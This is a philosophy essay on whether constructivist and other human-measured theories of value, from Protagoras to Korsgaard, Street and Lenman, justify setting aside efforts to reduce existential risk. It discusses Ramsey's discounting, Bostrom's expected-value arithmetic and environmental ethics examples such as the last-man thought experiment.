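# Constructivist views of value and whether existential risk can be set aside for now

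## The argument for setting existential risk aside

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Several philosophers think that reducing such risks matters more than almost anything else people could do, mainly because so many people might live in the future. One way to resist this conclusion starts from constructivism, the view that truths about value, or about what people have reason to do, follow from the standpoint of agents who value and reason, rather than from facts independent of those agents. Constructivism belongs to a looser family of human-measured views, on which things have value only in relation to human judgement, concern or experience. If some view of this kind is right, it can seem that an outcome millions of years away, which nobody can foresee and nobody now alive will feel, gives nobody a reason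 to act today.

### Ramsey's picture of the world

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey expressed a similar attitude on 28 February 1925, in a talk to the Apostles, a secret discussion society at the university. He said that, unlike his friends, he did not feel humble before the vastness of the heavens. The stars might be large, but they could not think or love, and he took no credit for weighing nearly seventeen stone (about 107 kilograms). *F. P. Ramsey* (Mellor, 1995) quotes him as saying that his picture of the world "is drawn in perspective, and not like a model to ...", with human beings in the foreground and the stars as small as threepenny bits.

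Ramsey then applied the same perspective to time. One day the world would cool and everything would die, but that was a long way off, and "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing". Russell quotes this wording in *My Philosophical Development* (1959), while Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, has "compound interest" instead. "Discount" fits better, since Ramsey is converting a distant loss into its present value.

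This passage contains two separate ideas: a view of what value is, and a discount that gives less weight to whatever is far away. *Is There Anything to Discuss* (Shaplin, 2017) reproduces more of the talk, including Ramsey's remark that if he were to write out his view of the world he would call it "What I feel" and not "What I believe". The world thrilled him and depressed some of his listeners, and neither feeling could correspond to the fact, because "the fact is not in itself good or bad". The discount does not follow from this view of value. A person could agree that value comes from human feeling and still feel strongly about remote things, as Bertrand Russell did. Russell quoted the passage to say that he did not share Ramsey's feelings, and that thinking about the nebula in Andromeda made him happier than thinking about Genghis Khan. He added that there is no arguing about feelings.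 If that is so, Ramsey had no grounds for telling someone who minds about the distant future that they are making a mistake.

Ramsey was also describing how to feel about the world cooling, which nobody can stop, and he drew no conclusion about an end that people might prevent.

Three years later, Ramsey published what looks like the opposite opinion. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save, and assumed that later enjoyments count for as much as earlier ones. To discount them, he wrote, is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". He was rejecting what economists now call pure time preference, giving a benefit less weight merely because it comes later.

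The assumption has large consequences. Ramsey called the highest rate of enjoyment a community could attain or approach "bliss". His rule is that the rate of saving, multiplied by the marginal utility of money (what one more pound adds to enjoyment), should equal the gap between bliss and the present rate of enjoyment. On his illustrative figures, a family with £500 a year should save about £300 of it, and he admitted that the rule requires far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. If the future counts at full weight, people today may owe it a great deal, and the case for reducing existential risk relies on the same reasoning.

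In the second part of the paper, Ramsey also worked out what changes if a community discounts future utility at a constant rate. His example was a rate at which utility loses half its weight every hundred years.

Dasgupta considers how Ramsey could have held both opinions. He notes that Ramsey may have changed his mind, or may have put on "Sunday-best clothes" for a journal, but prefers the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was giving his personal discount rate in 1925 and the rate proper to a public decision in 1928. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, suspect instead that the 1928 line repeated the economic orthodoxy of the day and may not have been Ramsey's own view. The texts do not settle the question. If Akao is right, though, the 1925 talk gives very little support to anyone who wants governments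 to ignore the distant future, because Ramsey was describing a private perspective.

### The imperative

The argument is against a position much more recent than Ramsey's talk. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, defined an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An existential catastrophe is the actual destruction of that potential.

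Extinction is the plainest case of existential catastrophe, but there are others. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, mentions a stable global totalitarian regime from which the world never escapes, and a superintelligent AI that takes control from humanity, creates a future of almost no value, and conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas. On a human-measured view of value, one might say that the world after extinction is neither good nor bad, because no human beings are left to judge it. That reasoning doesn't apply to a permanent tyranny, because the people living under it could still judge it.

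Why should any of this come first? The best-known answer is a piece of arithmetic by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013). Suppose the earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, each living for about a century. That makes room for 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten thousand trillion, and Bostrom treats the figure as conservative because it leaves out any settlement of space. Now suppose that some project reduces the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻², a millionth of it is 10⁻⁸, and the expected gain (the size of the benefit times the chance of securing it) is:

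10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

So a reduction in risk too small for anyone to measure has the same expected value as saving a hundred million people. If the calculation is right, hardly any other use of time or money could match that.

Longtermism is the more general view that effects on the far future have great moral importance. Beckstead (2013) gave an early statement of it in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, arguing that, from a global perspective, what matters most in expectation is doing what is best for the general path along which our descendants develop. *Beyond Existential Risk* defines the strong form as the view that the most important feature of today's most important decisions is their effect on the long-term future.

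Bostrom turned the arithmetic into a rule of thumb called Maxipok. It says that people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* objects that this ignores lasting differences in value among the futures in which humanity avoids catastrophe. In its example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero but make civilisation 5 per cent worse at all future times. Maxipok implies that people should create the government, even though the expected loss in value is greater than the expected gain.

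Both sides of that dispute agree that the far future counts. The phrase in Bostrom's rule that matters for the argument from human-measured value is "the impartial good". Ramsey's perspective is the view from a particular place. Bostrom's sum is much more like the model to scale, because it gives a life in the year one million the same weight as a life today.

Bostrom's assumptions give about ten million new lives a year for a billion years. Under Ramsey's own example of a discount rate, each life counts for half as much with every hundred years that pass before it begins. All those future lives are then equivalent to about 1.4 billion present lives, nearly all of it from the next five centuries, and the same tiny reduction in risk is worth about fourteen lives instead of a hundred million. Anyone who accepts that discount can avoid Bostrom's conclusion without a theory of what value is.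 Those who agree with Ramsey in 1928 that such a discount is indefensible need another way to avoid it, and one candidate is the claim that value depends on human beings.

### The argument in steps

No canonical text contains the argument in full. Put together from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. Things have value only in relation to human beings who value them.
2. Nobody can know how present acts will turn out for the distant future.
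3. Or, if they can, distant outcomes still make no difference to anyone's present experience.
4. What nobody can know, or what nobody feels, gives no reason to act now.
5. The imperative to reduce existential risk rests on distant outcomes.

So people may set the imperative aside for now.

This is a reconstruction, and most authors who hold one of the premises do not hold the rest. Ramsey is a fair example. He thought that facts are not good or bad in themselves, which is near to the first premise, and he gave the distant future almost no weight. But he never called it unknowable. He predicted flatly that the world would cool and everything would die. (Astronomers now expect the brightening sun to make the earth too hot long before that.)

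Because the second and third premises are alternatives, there are two arguments here. One is about ignorance. Philosophers use "cluelessness" to mean having no adequate basis for judging whether an act's total consequences are better or worse than those of its alternatives. Someone who is clueless in this sense may doubt that Bostrom's sum can guide anyone. This doubt does not depend on where value comes from, because a person who thinks values are independent of us can be just as clueless about the year one million.

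In the other argument, the problem with distant outcomes is that they are not part of anyone's life now. The claim about human valuers raises the question of whose valuing counts, and the argument works only if the answer is "ours, at present". Restricting the answer to the present is a strong claim that needs separate support. The first premise does not provide it, because people in the distant future, if there are any, will be human valuers too. Adding experientialism, the view that only conscious experiences are good or bad in themselves, does not help either, because a pain in the year 3000 will be as much an experience as a pain today.

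The fourth premise is the most ambitious of the five. People routinely act on outcomes that are uncertain and that they do not yet feel, as when they pay into a pension or vaccinate a child. Defenders of the premise must therefore exempt ordinary prudence while still excluding the distant future. They could say that ordinary cases involve at least a roughly known probability, or a living person whose later experience is at stake.

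The fifth premise describes Bostrom's arithmetic correctly. Roughly eight billion people are alive now, which is less than a millionth of 10¹⁶, so nearly all of the value in the sum lies in the future. But a case for reducing existential risk can also rest on the danger to people who are already alive, since a catastrophe within the next few decades would kill or harm them too. That case would hold even if everything else in the argument were true.

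### What setting it aside could mean

The phrase "may set aside for now" in the conclusion can express at least three claims, which are easy to confuse because all of them can lead people to do nothing this year.

Someone might mean that existential risk, so far as it concerns the distant future, gives no reason to act at all. Every distant life counts as zero in Bostrom's sum, so distant lives add nothing to the total, however many there are. This follows from the fourth premise as it stands, however easy the remedy. If people could secure a million further years of good lives by pressing a button, those lives would give them no reason to press it.

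A more modest claim is that the reason exists but is weaker than Bostrom supposes. Ramsey's "almost nothing" fits this claim because it leaves some reason to act. How much this changes depends on how the reason is weakened. If every distant life counts for a thousandth of a present one, the hundred million lives in Bostrom's result become a hundred thousand, which is still an enormous benefit from so small a reduction in risk. Only a discount that compounds with time, like the one in Ramsey's example, brings the figure down to fourteen. Beard and Kaczmarek defend caring less about wellbeing the later it comes, but still conclude that this probably does not weaken the case for reducing existential risk.

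The claim might instead be only that nobody has to act yet on the reason to reduce existential risk. Bostrom may then be entirely right about what is at stake. Views about the nature of value don't support this claim, which depends instead on how soon a catastrophe could come and whether people who start later could prevent it just as well. Even a committed longtermist could accept the claim for a danger a billion years away, but would have to reject it for one that might arrive within decades and that nobody could undo afterwards.

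## What it means for value to be constructed by human beings

The claim that things have value only in relation to human beings is one side of an old dispute. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* applies the same question to human beings: do we value things because they are valuable, or are they valuable because we value them? Constructivists give the second answer. Realists give the first, and think that friendship would be worth having even if nobody had ever thought so, and that people who value it are getting something right.

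The second answer is ambiguous, because "we" could mean each person separately, a society, or anyone able to reason, and "valuing" could mean a passing feeling or a conviction that has survived years of criticism. The choice matters for existential risk because a person can be wrong about the importance of the distant future on only some of these readings.

### Protagoras and the measure of all things

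Protagoras, who taught argument and politics in Greek cities in the fifth century BCE, began his *Truth* with the claim that man is the measure of all things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Protagoras* (2020) says some of the claim's ambiguity may have been deliberate, since it opened a public performance and had to catch the audience's attention.

Plato, Aristotle and Sextus Empiricus all took "man" to mean each individual. If the wind feels warm to one person and cold to another, it is warm for one and cold for the other, and neither is mistaken. Protagoras applied this to judgements as well as sensations, so each person would also be the measure of whether an act is right. He claimed that people measure how things are for them, whether warm or cold, good or bad, but not that things exist only when people notice them, so a follower of Protagoras can believe in an asteroid that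 nobody has seen.

Democritus and Plato replied that the saying refutes itself, because if every judgement is true, so is the judgement that Protagoras is wrong. Protagoras can escape by saying that each judgement is true only for the person who makes it, so that his saying is true for him and false for Plato. But then nobody can contradict anybody else. If Toby Ord judged existential risk to be urgent and Ramsey judged it to be negligible, each would be right for himself, and they would have nothing to dispute. In the *Theaetetus*, Plato has Socrates defend Protagoras by arguing that no one's judgement is truer than anyone else's, but that some people are wiser because they can change how things appear to others in ways that benefit those people.

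Plato had a separate argument about predictions, which Keeling (2020), in *Plato, Protagoras, and Predictions*, calls the Future Argument. If a layman expects to get a fever and a doctor expects that he won't, they can't both be right, however things seem to each of them now. So even if human beings are the measure of what is good, their beliefs don't determine what will happen, and much of the disagreement about existential risk is about what will happen.

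If "man" means humanity in general, an individual can be wrong about value too, because the standard no longer belongs to that individual. *A Study On Protagorean Objectivism*, a Durham University thesis, defends an objectivist reading of Protagoras that begins from a speech Plato gives him in the *Protagoras*. In the speech, early human beings have fire and technical skill but no political wisdom. Whenever they gather, they wrong one another, so they scatter again and start to die out. Zeus, afraid that the race will perish, sends Hermes to give justice and shame to everyone, unlike medicine, which only a few people need to know. On this account, someone who saw no point in justice would be missing what allows human beings to live together.

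The philosopher Aaron James named his chapter "Constructing Protagorean Objectivity", in a 2012 collection of essays on constructivism, after Protagoras. His earlier dissertation, *The Objectivity of Practical Reasons*, contains the basic proposal that a judgement about reasons is true if and only if a person would reach it by excellent practical reasoning in ideal conditions for reflection. Such truth does not vary with the attitudes people happen to have, and James thinks people aspire to it even in matters of taste. It does not require "metaphysical independence", a realm of facts about reasons separate from us. Laurence (2013), reviewing the collection in *Constructivism in Practical Philosophy*, similarly describes the chapter's theory as one that constructs reasons from a procedure of sound practical judgement.

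On James's account, human judgment determines what is valuable only when people reason well, so Ramsey could sincerely judge the cooling of the world to be worth "almost nothing" and still be wrong.

### Rawls and the agreement behind the veil

The term "constructivism" entered modern moral philosophy in 1980, when John Rawls published the lectures "Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), Rawls was worried about political stalemates in which each side claims to see the moral truth and accuses the other of being blind to it. He proposed treating objectivity as a practical problem. People who disagree about what matters still have to settle how to live under the same institutions, and none of them has privileged access to the answer.

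Rawls's procedure starts with citizens who are free and equal and who must agree on fair terms of cooperation. They choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they are or what they deeply care about, so nobody can tailor the terms to suit themselves. The principles they would agree to are the principles of justice. (Rawls had already used the veil in 1971 to ask how much each generation should save for the next.) The proposal is constructivist because the citizens settle what justice is rather than discover it. Rawls writes that "there are no moral facts" apart from the procedure.

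Southwood, in *Constructivism About Reasons*, illustrates this idea with an example from Rawls. Suppose a group of people gamble voluntarily, the odds are fair and no one cheats. However the money is distributed at the end of the evening, that distribution is fair, and there is no further standard by which the wrong person could have won. Constructivists think a whole class of truths works like this.

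Lenman (2012), in *Expressivism and Constructivism*, identifies four marks of constructivist views. First, human beings must be able to follow the procedure or apply the criterion. Lenman supports this with a saying attributed to Confucius, "If the Way were remote from humanity, it would not be the Way." Second, the description of the procedure or criterion must already contain ideals such as rationality or reasonableness, so the aim is not to reduce ethics to psychology. Third, following it makes an answer correct rather than merely detecting one that was already correct. Fourth, people care about the result because it helps them with a practical problem, not because they are curious about how things are.

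Rawls, though, was constructing only justice. The citizens behind the veil have reasons to prefer some principles to others, and he does not try to explain where those reasons come from. T. M. Scanlon's constructivist account of right and wrong also leaves the source of reasons unexplained, and Scanlon himself is inclined to be a realist about them. So a person can accept everything Rawls says about justice, or Scanlon about wrongness, and still believe that the survival of humanity is valuable independently of anyone's opinion. The argument for setting existential risk aside needs a constructivism about all reasons, which Christine Korsgaard and Sharon Street have tried to provide.

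### From valuing anything to valuing humanity

Korsgaard begins with the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether it is really a reason to act. To answer, they draw on what Korsgaard calls practical identities, descriptions under which they value themselves. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Camille thinks of herself as an artist, a French citizen and Auguste's lover, and these descriptions give her obligations to her pupils and compatriots, among others.

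None of these identities can give Camille reasons to act unless she endorses it on reflection. She could give up painting, and she would then lose her reasons to paint. So when she treats her work as worth doing, she relies on her own capacity to reflect and choose as the source of its worth. Korsgaard concludes that Camille must value that capacity if she is to value anything. Other people have the same capacity, and its being Camille's doesn't make it special, so it would be incoherent for her to value it only in herself. Korsgaard calls this capacity "humanity" and derives the ordinary duties of morality from the requirement to value it. These duties apply even to a Mafioso, because he cannot justify what he does by principles that hold for everyone.

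If this argument works, it gives constructivism all the authority a realist could want, without independent moral facts. Many critics doubt that it works. Some think it implicitly depends on realism, because Korsgaard needs humanity to have unconditional value, and that looks very much like the sort of fact she was supposed to do without. Others object to the step from being a condition of value to having value. The capacity to choose might make value possible without itself being valuable, just as oxygen is a condition of every ordinary fire but does not burn.

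Korsgaard replies that these principles are constitutive of being a rational agent, as being a habitable shelter is constitutive of being a house. We can see that a house without a roof is defective without appealing to an independent fact about the goodness of shelter. Likewise, an agent who ignores the principles of practical reason is failing at something that agents, simply by acting, are already trying to do. This answers the charge of hidden realism, at least if agency has such constitutive principles, but it seems less effective against the second objection. The principles might require only that people take the means to their ends and avoid contradicting themselves, and Korsgaard needs a further argument to show that agents must value humanity in everyone.

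Street presses the point in her own chapter in the 2012 collection. According to another review of the book, E-International Relations' *Constructivism in Practical Philosophy*, her main objection is that an agent's valuing something does not imply that the agent is valuable. Street imagines a rational species of social insect. As Laurence tells it, the species has moral philosophers who accept constructivism and joyfully affirm that only their queen has value. If such insects are possible, a creature can value something wholeheartedly, and reason well, without valuing itself or its fellows.

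### Two organisms and a plant

Street's view is Humean: what people have reason to do depends on the values they happen to have. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street (2010) argues that it is inadequate to describe constructivism in terms of procedures, and that it should instead be described in terms of the practical standpoint, the point of view of a creature that already takes some things to count in favour of others. In a 2008 paper, she says that a fact X is a reason for agent A to do Y when the judgement that it is "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons". For Street, being a reason consists in passing this test.

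That doesn't let people have whatever reasons they like, and *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) sets out in detail an example of Street's that shows why. In the example, two very simple organisms have a single value each, one its own survival and the other its own death. Neither is making a mistake, because no standard outside the organism and no other value inside it could condemn the value it has.

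Now the survival-valuing organism comes across a plant that it does not know is poisonous. It has a reason not to eat the plant. If it judges that it should eat, its own value and the fact that the plant is poisonous together make that judgement false. Had the plant been nutritious, the same value would have given it a reason to eat. The death-valuing organism has the opposite reasons, so it should eat the poisonous plant and leave the nutritious one alone. Both organisms have these reasons whether or not they realise it.

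So a person needs only one value and one fact to make an error. Someone with more than one value can also err in a second way, by holding a value that clashes with the rest of what they care about. Street also thinks that certain rules are part of the concept of judging. In Greif's illustration, Joe says he absolutely must be home by midnight and knows that the last train is the only way to get there, but sees no reason at all to catch it. In Street's view, Joe hasn't really judged that he must be home, so he isn't judging badly.

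Greif thinks this allows less room for error than Street claims. Suppose Joe values both his long-term health and smoking. If he starts from health, he should give up smoking, but if he starts from smoking, he should stop worrying about his health. Street answers that people should begin with their most strongly held judgements, because these are more truly their own. Greif objects that a Joe who starts from the weaker value is still valuing, only badly, so the rule cannot be part of what valuing is. If so, Street has brought in a substantive norm of the kind her theory was meant to avoid. This is a serious difficulty, and it also matters in practice, because many people care both about comfort this year and about the world their grandchildren will live in. Without some ordering of these concerns, they cannot use Street's test to decide which should give way.

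The more common objection is that the theory leads to relativism. The standard example is an ideally coherent Caligula, a tyrant with perfectly consistent attitudes who values torturing people for fun above all else. On Street's definition, he has no reason to stop. Greif concludes that the theory is a form of individual relativism under a new name. Bagnoli, who defends a Kantian version of constructivism, argues that Humean versions cannot justify ethical judgements meant to have authority over everyone.

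Street accepts this relativity but denies that it is a disaster. She writes that if people had entered the world with radically different values, their reasons would have been correspondingly different. But people did not enter the world with Caligula's values, and their concern for others is no weaker for being contingent. On this view, everyone else can still have excellent reasons to lock Caligula up, but they can't truthfully tell him that he has overlooked a reason of his own. Readers who find that intolerable will have to look for a way to repair Korsgaard's argument or return to realism.

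### Norms people can live with together

Street's definition may also be circular, because it explains reasons by appeal to judgements about reasons. Lenman argues by analogy that one must already know what fish are to know what a judgement about fish is, so nobody could explain fish by starting from judgements about them. In the same collection, Scanlon argues that weighing judgements against each other yields true conclusions only if some of them were sound to begin with, and Nadeem Hussain argues that whether a judgement passes scrutiny is itself a normative question, which needs further scrutiny, and so on without end.

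Lenman agrees with Street that testing judgements against one another need not be viciously circular, just as sailors can repair a boat at sea plank by plank while standing on the rest of it. But he thinks the judgements being tested must rest on something more basic than beliefs about reasons, and suggests desires in a broad sense. On this view, to call something a reason is to favour letting it guide what people do, provided that it and the concerns it serves survive criticism. This is a form of expressivism, the view that moral language expresses attitudes rather than describing moral facts.

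The constructivist view also makes morality a joint undertaking. *The Possibility of Moral Community*, Lenman's summary of a research project for the British public funder UKRI, compares moral inquiry with a political process and contrasts it with science. The task is to find moral understandings that people are able to live with and, "crucially, to live with together". Lenman's 2024 book of the same title argues that rational creatures somewhat like us could live under shared standards of this kind and expect one another to conform to them. *Précis of The Possibility of Moral Community* (Lenman 2026), in the journal *Analysis*, summarises the book.

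On Lenman's view, the standard for judging one person's values includes what other people could live with, so his "we" is plural in a way that Street's is not. Someone who has to live under a shared norm can have grounds to criticize it even if its supporters are perfectly coherent.

### Views that are easy to mistake for constructivism

Someone who says "the year 3000 doesn't matter" could be relying on any of several theories. According to simple subjectivism, a thing is good for a person if the person approves of it, so a sincere speaker can't be wrong. Street's definition is related to this view. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, calls it subjectivist because it makes a person's reasons depend on what that person in fact values, but adds that constructivist views are subjectivist to different degrees. On Street's view, however, approval alone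 doesn't settle whether a thing is good for a person. If the speaker has also spent a career trying to protect a language or a cathedral for the remote future, the remark about the year 3000 may well fail Street's test.

Cultural relativism makes what is right depend on the society rather than the individual, so whatever a society accepts is right for its members. Rawls's view is different, even though he appeals to the history and traditions of a democratic public. His principles of justice are those that citizens would choose under fair conditions, and these may be quite unlike the principles they now accept. A society that cares nothing for its descendants could therefore be unjust by Rawls's standard, even if relativism gave no grounds for criticizing it.

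Experientialism is the view that only conscious experiences have value. It is about which things have value, whereas constructivism is about what gives them value. A realist can therefore be an experientialist and believe that pain is bad whatever anyone thinks of it, and a constructivist can reject experientialism. If a person cares whether an old forest survives in a place that nobody will ever visit, and this concern fits with everything else the person values, then on Street's account there is a reason to protect the forest even though no experience depends on it. So constructivism does not support the idea that only present experience counts.

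### What the two versions leave open

Suppose Korsgaard is right that every rational agent must value humanity. If a duty to reduce existential risk follows, it binds everyone, including people with no interest in the distant future, and nobody could escape it by pointing out that humans construct values. Kantian constructivism would then give little support to the argument for setting existential risk aside. It is less clear that the duty does follow. Korsgaard uses "humanity" to mean the capacity for rational choice, not the human species. Valuing that capacity plainly rules out gambling with the lives of existing rational beings, but it takes more argument to show that people must also make sure there are rational beings in a million years.

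On the Humean version, the answer depends on the person. A grandmother who wants her grandchildren to live out their lives has a reason to prevent a catastrophe that would kill them, if there is something she can do. Like the organism in front of the poisonous plant, she has this reason even if she has never heard of the danger and feels nothing about it. This counts against the argument's fourth premise, that people have no reason to act on what they don't know or feel. Someone else might coherently care only about the next ten years. Greif doubts that Street's theory can evaluate distant times, but even if it can, it gives this person no reason to care about the year one million.

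Humean constructivism also doesn't support a general permission to set existential risk aside. On Street's view, a longtermist who values every future life equally, and whose other judgements support this, has very strong reasons to reduce existential risk and may not set them aside. At most, Humean constructivism could establish that some people may do so, depending on what else they care about. Lenman's version adds the question of who has to be able to live with the norms. The idea of a moral community does not by itself determine whether it includes people not yet born. Lenman has written elsewhere about whether human extinction matters.

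## Whether values held now can apply to the distant future

People who make a will care now about what happens after they die. This casts doubt on one step in the argument for setting existential risk aside, which goes from "value comes from valuers" to "value concerns only the people who are doing the valuing now".

### Where value comes from and what it is about

Environmental philosophers have argued about a similar inference since the 1970s, because it seems to threaten their subject. If humans create all value, then perhaps a forest or a fish matters only insofar as it is useful to humans. The American philosopher J. Baird Callicott accepts that humans create all value but rejects this conclusion. He thinks value can be anthropogenic, meaning that humans generate it, without being anthropocentric, meaning that it is about humans.

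The main example in Callicott's *Intrinsic Value in Nature* (1995) is the Devil's Hole pupfish, a thumb-sized fish that lives in a desert pool. Edwin Pister, a California state biologist, fought to save it all the way to the US Supreme Court and won. People kept asking Pister what good the fish was, and he eventually found that answering "What good are you?" worked. Most of us hope to be useful, but we don't think we would lose our worth if we stopped being useful.

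Callicott treats "value" as primarily a verb. On his account, people value things much as they desire things, and something has intrinsic value when somebody values it for its own sake. The account doesn't limit what a person can value in that way. *J. Baird Callicott on Value* (KBJ, 2008) quotes an earlier passage in which Callicott argues that anyone who can value people for their own sake can value land for its own sake too.

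John O'Neill, a British philosopher, diagnoses the mistake as a confusion between the source of value and its object. O'Neill (1992), in *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value*, tests the distinction on emotivism, an early and simple form of expressivism. It is hard to make value depend on people more completely than that. O'Neill writes "H!" for a hurrah, and points out that an emotivist can say:

H! (My great grand-children live in a world without poverty)

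H! (Rain forests exist after the extinction of the human species)

A speaker can cheer today for things that will happen, if at all, long after the speaker's death. Conversely, W. D. Ross believed that there are objective moral facts, but also that a universe without minds would contain nothing good in itself. So a theory of where value comes from does not determine what is valuable or when it is valuable.

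### Whose standards apply

O'Neill's distinction leaves open whose standards should count when centuries separate the people who make a judgement from the people who live with the results. One could judge the future by present standards or by the standards of whoever is alive at the time. One could also hold that nothing is good or bad once no valuer remains.

Suppose a company buries toxic waste in drums that will leak in 300 years and poison the local wells. This is bad by present standards, since nearly everyone thinks that poisoning people is bad and few think it matters when those people live. The people who drink the water will presumably agree. The claim that value ends with the last valuer doesn't excuse the company, because those people will be valuers. So for an ordinary harm to later people, it makes little difference whether we judge it by present standards or by theirs.

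Whose standards count can affect whether the directors have a reason to prevent the poisoning. If only the victims' standards count, the directors may ask why they should care about the standards of people they will never meet. On Street's theory, the victims' hatred of poison gives the directors a reason only if it connects with something the directors value.

The philosopher Richard Routley, who later took the name Sylvan, proposed a harder case in 1973. The last man alive after a general collapse destroys every living thing he can reach. No human will ever suffer from this or miss what he destroys. Routley expected readers to feel that the man does wrong, and thought that most Western ethics could not explain why. Routley and Routley later called this fault "human chauvinism", the assumption that value and morality depend only on what interests or concerns human beings. The Ethics Centre's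 *Thought experiment the last man on earth* observes that killing the animals would clearly be wrong under modern ethical theories, so the remaining difficulty is mostly explaining why it would be wrong to destroy the trees.

People today, including O'Neill's emotivist, can use present standards to condemn the last man for destroying the trees. He would not be condemned by the standards of his own time, because the only human attitudes left are his, and he approves. If value ends with the last valuer, the loss of the trees stops mattering when he dies.

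Callicott writes that if there were no valuing subjects, "nothing would be valuable", but this does not commit him to that last position. It describes a world with no valuers, and the last man's world has had billions. Callicott also discusses Holmes Rolston's argument that lemurs value their own lives, and that even a plant, though not conscious, defends its life as an end in itself. If Rolston is right, the animals and plants around the last man are valuers too.

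Weber (2017), in *Intrinsic Value and the Last Last Man*, argues that the last man thought experiment runs into a dilemma when people use it to show that nature has intrinsic value. The point here requires only that someone who thinks human beings are the source of all value can consistently object to what the last man does.

The choice of standard matters most if our descendants have values very different from ours. In ten thousand years, people might have lost all interest in friendship and truth, and might spend contented lives doing something we would find pointless. That outcome would be sad by our standards but fine by theirs.

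Present values may be a poor standard for judging the distant future. A devout villager of 1700 would have found much of modern life appalling, and few people now think that this settles how good modern life is. But if we always judge a period by the values people hold at the time, nobody can object to a permanent tyranny that has trained its subjects to love it, which looks like a clear case of existential catastrophe. A more modest use of present values seems better than either approach. People now can value their descendants' freedom to work out their own values, and object only when something has corrupted that process. It is still hard to say what counts as corruption.

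### Valuing trilobites

The philosopher Robert Elliot has worked out in detail how present attitudes could determine what is valuable at all times. In *Facts About Natural Values*, Elliot (1996) proposes that to call something intrinsically valuable is to say that it is approved of under the attitudes the speaker has in the actual world at the time of speaking. He then checks whether someone who believes this can make the claims environmentalists want to make.

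On Elliot's view, trilobites, sea creatures that died out some 250 million years ago, had intrinsic value even though no human being was around to value them. He approves now of their having existed, and the properties he approves of are ones they had then. He doesn't need to have thought about trilobites, as long as he would approve of them if he did.

The same is true of the future. Suppose complex life survives long after the last conscious creature has died. If Elliot would now approve of this on considering it, it has value, even though he will be dead by then.

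Elliot even considers a world in which consciousness never evolved. He argues that such a world could still contain value, even if value depends on valuers, because he exists and is judging it from this world. He can likewise judge that wild nature would still have had value if he had grown up without green attitudes. By the standards he actually has, he would then have been a worse judge.

This is consistent, and it shows that human values can apply to the distant future. But the same method works for any attitudes. Someone who doesn't care about the year 3000 can project that indifference across all of time just as consistently. Elliot accepts this kind of relativism. If Jill says that wild nature has intrinsic value and Jack says that it has none, they don't strictly contradict each other, because each is reporting their own attitudes. They can still argue by drawing out what each other's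 attitudes imply. Elliot's proposal therefore gives people no reason to care about the distant future, though those who want to ignore it can only say that they don't care about it, not that their values can't apply to it.

### The former Klansman

In Elliot's theory, the standard for whether someone has a reason comes from the speaker's attitudes, while in Street's it comes from that person's own values, no matter who is speaking. Greif argues that this makes Street's theory shortsighted.

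His example is Alex, a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who deeply regrets what he did. It would be odd to regret it deeply and also think that it was fine, so Alex must think that he should not have been a member. That means he thinks he had a conclusive reason not to be one. The question is whether he actually had such a reason.

On Street's theory, the answer depends on what Alex valued at the time. If he had false beliefs about other races, and his values together with the truth would have given him a reason to leave, then he had that reason and his regret is correct. The same is true if he already cared about kindness and equality but was suppressing it. But if he knew all the relevant facts and was a racist at heart, with no other values strong enough to count against his racism, then he had no such reason, and he is wrong to regret his past in the way he does. Greif thinks a decent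 theory of reasons must allow Alex's regret to be correct even in this case.

Greif adapted this from an argument by Gary Jaeger. *The Wisdom of Hindsight and the Limits of Humean Constructivism* (Jaeger 2015) discusses reasons that people discover only in hindsight, because their values have changed rather than because they have learned new facts. These reasons can't have been constructed from a person's earlier outlook, since nothing in it supported them. Jaeger argues that if Street denies that they existed, she discounts reasons central to moral development.

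Greif then applies the argument to the future. Suppose that I will change so much that my later values hardly overlap with my present ones, and that I'm making no factual mistakes now. On Street's theory, he says, I can't correctly judge that later self, or even judge whether I want to become that person. I therefore can't set long-term goals for who I want to be, and am "locked" between the fairly recent past and the fairly near future.

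Greif offers this conclusion as an absurdity that counts against the theory, and it is hard to see it as a discovery about the future. Someone might still welcome it, reasoning that if I can't assess myself in forty years' time, I can hardly assess the people of the year 3000, so perhaps I may ignore them. But anyone who accepts the conclusion also has to accept the part about the past, and tell Alex that his regret is a mistake.

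The part about the future also seems too strong. Suppose that Alex, as he is today, hears of a drug that would bring back his old hatreds. On Street's theory, his present values determine whether he has a reason to refuse it, because he is the one deciding, and given those values he clearly does. But he can't truthfully say that the Alex who had taken the drug would have a reason to stop hating. So he can set goals for who he wants to be, even though he can't expect every possible later self to have a reason to share them.

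The objection about the past is harder to answer. Greif suggests that a defender of Street might treat regret as an expression of one's present values, but would then have to explain why regret seems to be about the past. Elliot's approach may help a little. Alex can be horrified by what he did to people in the past, in the same way that Elliot approves of trilobites. But he still has to give up the thought that he had a reason at the time to act differently, and for many people that thought is most of what regret is.

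Lenman's version of constructivism is more useful to Alex. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lenman thinks that anyone who deliberates must integrate their commitments over time, as a member of a community made up of their own past and future selves as well as other people. Alex's later self would then have some standing to criticise the earlier one, although it is not obvious how much.

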